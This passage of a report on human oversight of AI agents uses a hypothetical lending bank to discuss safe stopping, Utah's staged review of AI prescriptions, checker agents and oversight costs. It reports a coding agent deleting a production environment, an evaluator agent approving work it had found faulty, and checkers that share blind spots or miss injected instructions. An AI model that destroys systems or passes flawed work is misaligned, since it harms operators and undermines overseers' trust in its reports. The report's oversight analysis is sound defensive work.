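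The bank can test these reviews with planted errors, just as it tests the monitor. If officers found only 12 of 30 planted errors, the bank would need to change the review or give the officers more time.

### Stopping in a safe state

Suppose the bank also lets the system carry out approved loans. The system records the decision, pays the customer, creates a repayment schedule and sends a letter. If somebody stops it just after the payment, the customer has the money but the bank has no repayment schedule. If a colleague then restarts the run from the beginning, the system might pay the customer twice.

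Within one database, programmers can group steps into a transaction, so that all take effect or none do. A single transaction can't cover the bank's records, another bank's account and a letter in the post, so the bank has to decide in advance what a stop should do at each point.

| Last completed step | What an immediate stop leaves behind | Safer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Credit search | A mark on the applicant's file and no decision | An officer completes the application by hand |
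| Decision recorded | A decision the applicant knows nothing about | Keep the decision provisional until an officer confirms it |
| Payment sent | A loan without a repayment schedule | Create the schedule, then stop |
| Letter sent | A customer who may already have acted on it | Contact the customer and correct any mistake |

After a payment, finishing one more step is safer than stopping at once. For other steps, Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which the agent creates a draft or pending record and a separate step makes it final. If the run stops in between, staff can discard the draft. The bank can test its procedure by stopping simulated runs at random points and checking that the payments, records and letters agree.

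Gardhouse and Oueslati object that Article 14 treats halting an agent as straightforward, when the agent may act too fast for a person to stop it and may have no safe state to return to. They cite an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, leading to a 13-hour regional outage. A stop button would have been useless after the deletion. But Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state, which can be read as requiring the provider to design that state. Where no safe state is possible, the control has to apply before the agent acts.

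### Utah's staged review

Utah is trying a schedule that reduces human review as an AI system builds a track record. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorised pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month and every case involving an escalation or a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

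The first stage can detect common faults. But its 95% agreement threshold allows five disagreements in 100 patients, so a system that doctors disagreed with 8% of the time would still have an 18% chance of passing. The agreement rate may also be inflated if doctors see the system's prescription before forming their own view, as the mammography experiment suggests. The test would be stronger if they prescribed first and compared afterwards.

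Rare harm is much harder to find. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, there would be a 78% chance of no such case among 500 patients. The monthly samples are even less likely to reveal rare problems. If a fault affected ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month, the sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them, falling to 19% if the fault affected only two. Reviewing side effects helps find harm that patients report, but someone whose rash was never acne might stop using the cream without reporting it.

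These reviews apply only to the version in use at the time, so a new model should go back to an earlier stage.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has a similar design. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot's safeguards in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

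That is a fair description of the last stage, but continuous approval isn't necessarily better if tired reviewers accept nearly everything. A bank that copied the schedule could start by reviewing every refusal, then review a sample large enough to find the faults it most wants to prevent. It should sample small groups more heavily, because a 10% sample of 20 taxi drivers would include only two.

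### Is it enough to review decisions afterwards?

In their July 2026 study, which Microsoft helped fund, Reed and colleagues argue that to meet its duties, a firm must use technical means to restrict what an agent can do, as well as having a policy for reviewing its decisions. They start from the premise that the firm is responsible for the agent's actions. For example, when the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the authority blamed a poorly understood model, but the data protection regulator rejected that defence. Yet firms can't reliably predict what an agent will do, and a review may find the harm only after it has happened. Data protection law also requires organisations to build safeguards into a system's design.

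The argument that the law already requires technical restrictions on every agent goes too far. The two enforcement cases cited for such a duty give it little support. Britain's data protection regulator closed its investigation of Snap's chatbot in 2024 without a penalty, after the company revised its risk assessment. The German case against the clothing chain H&M concerned notes that managers kept about employees' private lives, not an autonomous AI. Article 14 also allows oversight measures that the deployer carries out.

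A firm can hardly write rules against actions it can't foresee, but the bank can avoid much of this problem by listing what the system may do and blocking everything else. Limits on the letter tool's wording, address and approval work this way and would stop many actions nobody had thought of. For actions the bank can't reverse, such limits are clearly better than later review.

The three conditions would not have helped the taxi driver, whose letter could have met them all. Checking her income against the payslips would have helped, but the bank had to know that the check was needed. Fixed limits also can't settle how to treat an applicant who earned little because she was ill. Reviewers can later find patterns that no single file shows, such as lower accepted incomes across 32 taxi drivers. Reed and colleagues want human reviewers to have real-time access to logs and, possibly, the authority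 to suspend a system. The bank's reviewers also need the authority to reopen past decisions, because finding the note would otherwise help only taxi drivers who apply later.

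## When is an added component worth the oversight it requires?

Every part the bank adds needs its own tests, security review and logs, and takes up time officers could spend elsewhere. Developers mostly advise firms to add as few parts as possible. The main objection is that some parts make a system safer or easier to supervise.

### The case for starting simple

In December 2024, Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes". It considered a single model call with retrieval and a few worked examples to be enough for many applications. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* likewise recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before creating others, and notes that fixed rules may suffice when a task needs little judgement.

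The advice has hardly changed since. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) as a single agent doing equivalent work. Some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better instructions to a single agent worked just as well. These observations come from practice rather than controlled experiments, but Anthropic earns money from tokens, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the waste.

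Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. On questions that required facts from several documents, a small Llama model scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repeats. On school mathematics, the best combination had three components and got 43% right, compared with 24% for all five.

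Liu also found that in every setting, at least one smaller set matched or beat the full set, but the best of 31 alternatives will often beat any one system by luck. The ten repeats are stronger evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full set did about as well as tools alone, so the extra parts no longer hurt performance but didn't improve it either, and a bank would still have to test and log them.

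### What stronger models have made unnecessary

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared one long session of a simple coding agent with four elaborate systems for building machine-learning models, keeping the underlying model, hardware and time limit the same. With the strongest models, none of the elaborate systems did better than the simple agent. Letting the model read files and run code made by far the largest difference, and further additions brought no significant gain. On 14 tasks, the single session produced medal-winning results by the standards of human competitions 56% of the time, compared with 33% for three agents that could message one another.

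Weaker models still benefit from added components. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), software that stronger models had written to guide GPT-5.4-mini raised its average score from 0.49 to 0.76. When the guided model was itself stronger, there were fewer errors to correct, and the software could turn right answers into wrong ones. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep customer data in-house, may therefore need components that a bank renting a leading model does not.

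Results from software repair support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares a minimal harness with the vendors' own. The vendor's harness added 11 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. But it added 7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and the scores come from different sources. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness with the same model and reports no statistically significant improvement. However, the study ran only 50 tasks, twice each, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

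A firm can find out which parts of an agent system it still needs by removing them one at a time. In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers simplified a system that builds complete applications. He first cut it back drastically, but performance fell and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed periodic restarts with a written handover, and Opus 4.6 no longer needed the work divided into short stages. He kept the planner and a separate evaluator, although the evaluator was worth using only on tasks the model could not yet do reliably alone.

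Removing a component is harder for a regulated firm because the removal is also a change to the system. If the lending bank listed its checking agent as a safeguard in its conformity assessment, removing the agent could be a substantial modification. The bank should state in that assessment what results would justify removing it.

### Parts that limit what the model can do

Nowaczyk takes the opposite view, arguing that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", because separate components confine faults and give engineers places to put checks. He supports this with design principles and a hypothetical system for diagnosing vehicle batteries, not with measurements. The argument is still persuasive for components that do something a language model does badly or should not do at all.

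A fixed calculator is the simplest example. If ordinary code applies the 40% limit, the bank doesn't have to retest the arithmetic when the model changes. The decision is also easier to explain, as long as the model copies the figures correctly.

A separate permission check also remains useful as models improve. Anthropic advises developers to remove old components, but in the same guide it recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that software can intercept and record them. Even narrow permissions may not be enough. In a 2026 engineering article, Anthropic points out that giving an agent a limited access key still assumes the model can't do much harm with it, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve. Its solution was to keep the keys where model-written code could not reach them.

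Whether a better model makes a component unnecessary depends on what the component is for. Restarts and short stages compensated for a weakness in the model, and became unnecessary once that weakness was gone. The guardrail that blocks unapproved refusal letters limits what the model is allowed to do. Without it, a more capable model could do more damage if a hidden instruction misled it.

### What the checking agent adds

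The value of an independent reviewer is harder to judge because the reviewer is usually another language model. Anthropic considers a separate verifying agent one of the few multi-agent designs that work consistently, including for compliance checks, partly because the verifier needs little information about how the work was done. But verifiers tend to approve work after one or two quick tests. In the application-building system, Anthropic's evaluator at first found real faults in the work, then justified approving it anyway. Correcting this took several rounds of new instructions.

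Suppose the lending system gets 4% of applications wrong, or 40 in 1,000. A checking agent that catches 75% of these errors finds 30 and leaves 10, so the error rate falls to 1%. If the checker also wrongly blocks 2% of the 960 correct applications, it stops about 19 more. Human reviewers then receive about 49 applications, or 4.9% of the total, and roughly three in five contain a real error. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first model and catches only 30% of the errors, it finds 12 and leaves 28, an error rate of 2.8%.

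The weaker checker sends only 31 files to people. A manager who looked at workload alone might therefore prefer it.

Overseeing the checker also takes staff time. To measure how many errors it catches, staff need a set of real errors. At a 4% error rate, they would have to examine 1,000 files to find about 40, which takes 167 hours at ten minutes a file. If the checker caught 30 of the 40, its true catch rate could be from about 60% to 86%. Suppose retesting after updates, the security review and the extra logs take another 213 hours in the first year, for a total of 380. The table is based on 6,000 applications a year and ten minutes for each file the checker sends to people.

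| Situation | Errors left per 1,000 files | Files sent to people per 1,000 | Staff hours per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% errors, checker catches 75% | 10 | 49 | 2.4 |
| 4% errors, checker catches 30% | 28 | 31 | 5.7 |
| 0.5% errors, checker catches 75% | 1 | 24 | 18 |

The last row shows what might happen after the bank moves to a better model. The checker is as good as before, but with few errors left to catch, five in six of the files it stops are correct. The row also understates the work involved, since staff would have to examine 8,000 files to find 40 errors.

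Spending 2.4 hours is reasonable to prevent a wrong refusal but excessive to correct a misspelt employer's name. The calculation assumes that officers correct every error the checker sends them. If they correct only 80%, the best case leaves 1.6% of applications wrong instead of 1%. If officers already review every refusal, the bank should count only the wrong refusals that they would have missed without the checker.

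### Shared blind spots

The assumed 2% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, the lending bank's checker would leave 1.3% of applications wrong and send 18% of all applications to people.

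Adding checkers helps less than their number suggests. The same review cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even judges of different kinds were wrong in the same places, so using one after the other gained little.

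Planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. In *HALLMARK* (2026), two models caught 87% to 94% of false citations that researchers made by altering real ones, but only about 73% of those that another language model invented. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends testing a checker on the first model's actual mistakes. The bank can still use planted errors to find obvious weaknesses, but it should estimate the catch rate from the drafting agent's own mistakes.

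*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists three ways to make a reviewer independent besides using a different model: the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the draft, has no memory of earlier reviews of it, and is not subordinate to the agent it checks. In the taxi driver's case, what the checker reads probably matters more than who made it. A checker from another developer might well accept the income of €2,210 if it loaded the same note about taxi drivers, while one using the agent's own model might object if it saw only the payslips. Ordinary code that compares the two figures would be cheaper to run than either and wouldn't share a language model's assumptions about taxi drivers.

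When the drafter and checker agree, nobody looks further, although both may be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of opposite claims to expose some of these shared errors. The bank could ask the checker, in separate calls, whether the income matches the payslips and whether it differs from them. If the checker answers yes both times, at least one answer is wrong and an officer should review the file.

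### Research on design choice in regulated settings

Two 2026 papers offer advice specifically for regulated organisations. In May, Safin and Balta proposed rating a system from 1 to 5 on both autonomy and agency (what it can see and affect). The more a system works without people, the less it should be able to see and affect. In tool fencing, one of their six design tactics, the tool itself rejects calls outside set limits, such as the limit on the letter tool's address.

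The paper applies the tactics to two public-sector systems but does not measure error rates or compare designs with and without a tactic, and it calls for such tests. Its ratings also depend on context. The document-sorting system's emails rank at level 4 for agency because they are easy to reverse, but the lending bank's letters belong at level 5. The framework is useful for describing a design, but it doesn't show which design is safer.

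Ali and colleagues collected more data in a bank trial reported in November. A panel watched vendors demonstrate ten agent platforms and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities, such as memory and tool use. The platforms fell into three clear groups, which stayed the same when the researchers changed how they weighted the scores. But platforms that scored high on one capability usually scored high on the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.98 out of 1), which suggests that a good demonstration raised all nine scores. The bank had also helped vendors prepare, relied on them for speed and cost figures, and did not test the platforms against attacks.

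From this experience, the researchers propose a different procedure. A platform first has to pass tests of its permissions, audit trail and resistance to injection, and only then does the bank score its capabilities. They have not yet tried the pass-or-fail stage. It is sensible all the same, because a high score for planning cannot make up for a tool that ignores its permissions. They also suggest calculating the net value of each use:

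An added component is worth the oversight it requires if the labour it saves, the errors it avoids and the extra revenue it generates are together worth more than its computing and tool costs, the cost of overseeing it and the expected losses from its wrong actions.

They hypothesize that the last two terms will often dominate in finance. Neither paper measured what a single component adds, so a bank has to measure this itself.

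### Six questions about one component

Before adding a part, the bank can answer six questions about it and the simplest alternative. The bank should reject the part if nobody can limit its permissions or remove it safely, whatever the expected gain. The table gives the answers for the letter tool.

| Question | Answer for the letter tool |
|---|---|
| What is the expected gain? | Officers now spend two minutes on each of 500 letters a month, about 17 hours in total. |
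| What new permissions does it need? | It reads one decision record and sends one letter to the address in that record. |
| What new failures can it cause? | It could send an unapproved letter, a duplicate, the wrong outcome or another customer's data. |
| What tests does it require? | Tests of ordinary code cover duplicates and addresses. If the model chooses the outcome or writes the text, the bank also needs thousands of whole runs. |
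| How does it affect explanations? | A letter written by the model could give a reason that played no part in the decision. |
| How can the bank remove it? | Staff cancel its key, clear the queue and send letters by hand, which takes about four hours a week. |

Most of the problems come from letting the model write the letter or send it unattended, and the bank doesn't need it to do either. The bank can build the letter from fixed sentences, take the outcome and reasons from the decision record, and have an officer check and send it. If checking and sending each letter takes 15 seconds, the officers spend about two hours a month on letters and save the other 15 hours.

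Sending letters unattended would save those last two hours, but it would remove the oversight described in the bank's assessment and probably require a new assessment. The bank should therefore add the tool with the button.

A lender that sends 1,000 letters a day might drop the button for approvals, since pressing it would take staff about four hours a day. It would have less reason to drop the button for refusals, because an officer has already spent 15 minutes reviewing each file and pressing the button adds only 15 seconds.
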